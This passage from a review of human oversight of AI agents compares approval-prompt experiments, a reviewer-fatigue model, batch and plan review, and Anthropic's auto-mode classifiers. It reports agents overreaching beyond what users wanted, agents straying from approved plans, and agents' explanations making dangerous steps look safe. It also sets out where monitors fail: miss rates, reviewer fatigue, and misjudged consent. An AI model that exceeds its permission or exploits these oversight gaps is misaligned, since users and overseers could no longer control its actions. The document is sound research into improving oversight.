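| Overreach prompts approved | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |
| Overreach blocked in total | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

People in the ask-each-time group approved 94.1% of the required actions and 40.3% of the overreach, which gives a d′ of about 1.8, so they were judging the requests to some extent. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, people had no other work to do, and more than a third of the requests were overreach. The experiments differ in too many ways to say which of these mattered most.

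Some approvals of overreach were not mistakes. In the ask-each-time group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have been glad of the call. Excluding that action, the approval rate falls to 32%.

Setting rules in advance could have spared people these decisions, but people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they usually said yes. People in this group approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead when asked at the time, and their "allow" rules let through the other 15.

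The 66.8% is not directly comparable with the 40.3%, because people who strongly objected to a kind of action could choose "never" and would not see a prompt for it. But this explains only part of the difference, since the approval rate is still 58% if each action that a "never" rule blocked counts as a refusal. Yan did not test why people approved more, but setting rules may have made them feel protected. People in all three groups reported a high level of control.

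Assignment to groups was not fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the rules group. But among the people recruited before then, the rules group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the ask-each-time group, so the extra recruits do not explain the result.

### How much reviewing one person can do

The second group in Yan's experiment saw barely half as many prompts as the first and did not block more overreach. With only 18 actions, however, few people can have been tired. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what might happen over a longer session. A guard program gives each of an agent's actions a risk score, allows the low-scoring ones and sends the rest to a person. The person's reliability, r, depends on how many requests they have already reviewed, ℓ:

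r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can handle before fatigue sets in. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action at first, half of them after 50 requests, and a fifth after 65.

Turan applied the model to 125 actions, of which 83 were risky enough to need approval or blocking. Dangerous actions get through if the guard sends the reviewer too few actions, or so many that the reviewer tires and approves the dangerous ones.

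| Capacity | Best share to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that get through | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking a person to review everything is therefore less safe in this model than having them review about two thirds of actions. But that result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which Turan did not measure on real people. The model also starts with a perfect reviewer, while Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands early in the session. About two thirds of the actions were risky, so the best share to review is probably much lower in ordinary work.

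Turan also had an AI model label the 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. It labeled 45 of them safe as the cautious reviewer and 87 as the pragmatic one. If human reviewers differ as much, some apparent misses will be disagreements about acceptable risk. Planted errors should therefore be actions that nearly everyone would refuse if they understood them.

### Fewer and larger decisions

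Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in their position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that supervising agents wears down the attention and skill it requires. They want developers and employers to treat the reviewer's mental limits as a design requirement. Many of their proposals would give reviewers fewer decisions to make or better conditions for making them.

Under bounded autonomy, an organisation decides in advance which actions an agent may take without asking. With batch review, the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then presents all the changes together, so a reviewer can see how they relate. This is hard when the changes arrive as 40 separate prompts.

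Batch review is safe only if someone can undo the actions. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check, because programmers normally keep earlier versions they can restore. No one can take back an email that has gone to a customer, so an action like that needs approval beforehand, either individually or as an explicit step in a plan.

Approving a plan works only if the agent then follows it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that a plan accurately described what the agent would do. They would not need to assume this if a program compared each action with the approved plan and requested approval again when the two differed.

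### Automated filtering

A filter lets the software handle routine actions and stop the risky ones. In the first version of auto mode that Anthropic described, reading files and editing the project need no check. Other actions go to a fast classifier that errs towards blocking, and a slower one rechecks anything it flags. Together they blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents. They missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. Because that sample is small, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

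The classifiers receive the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, because these might make a dangerous step seem safe. Adding the explanations and the results of earlier actions made the classifiers perform worse. A similar remedy for human reviewers is to show them the evidence without the persuasive text.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" some code changes as permission to overwrite their history. The user knows what they meant by the request, so they can better judge whether they consented, provided they read the approval prompt.

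A filter can also make dangerous requests a larger share of what a human reviewer sees. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous. At the rates above, the filter would stop about 17 of the dangerous actions and 40 of the safe ones. A reviewer who received all of these would see 57 requests instead of 10,000, and about three in ten would be dangerous instead of one in 500. The visual-search experiments suggest that people would then catch a larger share of the dangerous requests they see.

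The results from Yan's second group are a reason not to rely on this. Seven of the group's ten prompts were overreach, and the reviewers still approved 46% of that overreach. Reviewers may need to know why the filter stopped an action. The roughly three dangerous actions that the filter missed would also go ahead unseen. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

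### Rotation and better prompts

For the reviews that remain, Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, shifts, and rotation between tasks or between working with and without AI. They suggest planting errors and using the ones a reviewer misses to decide when that person needs a break or retraining. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing well. They also recommend that reviewers not benefit from approving, which is difficult when programmers supervise their own agents, because the programmers want the task finished.

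The paper collects these ideas from research on automation and does not test them on people approving agents' actions. Breaks and rotation should help most with the decline over a session, and less with the five in six dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers approved early on.

Better prompts might help with those. A prompt could state what a command will change and whether anyone can undo it. It could also show how the command relates to earlier ones, since three steps that are harmless individually may together copy a customer list to a public site. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) sets out an experiment on this with 80 volunteers and four interfaces. Two of the interfaces contain the same facts, but one lists them by time and the other organises them around their combined consequences. Comparing these two shows the effect of organisation without extra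 information. The experiment includes both unsafe and legitimate requests, so it can distinguish better judgement from more refusals.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise as they happen. There is some evidence of adaptation, though. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching the work as a whole instead of approving each step. That can stop an agent heading in the wrong direction, but not a single command that does immediate damage.
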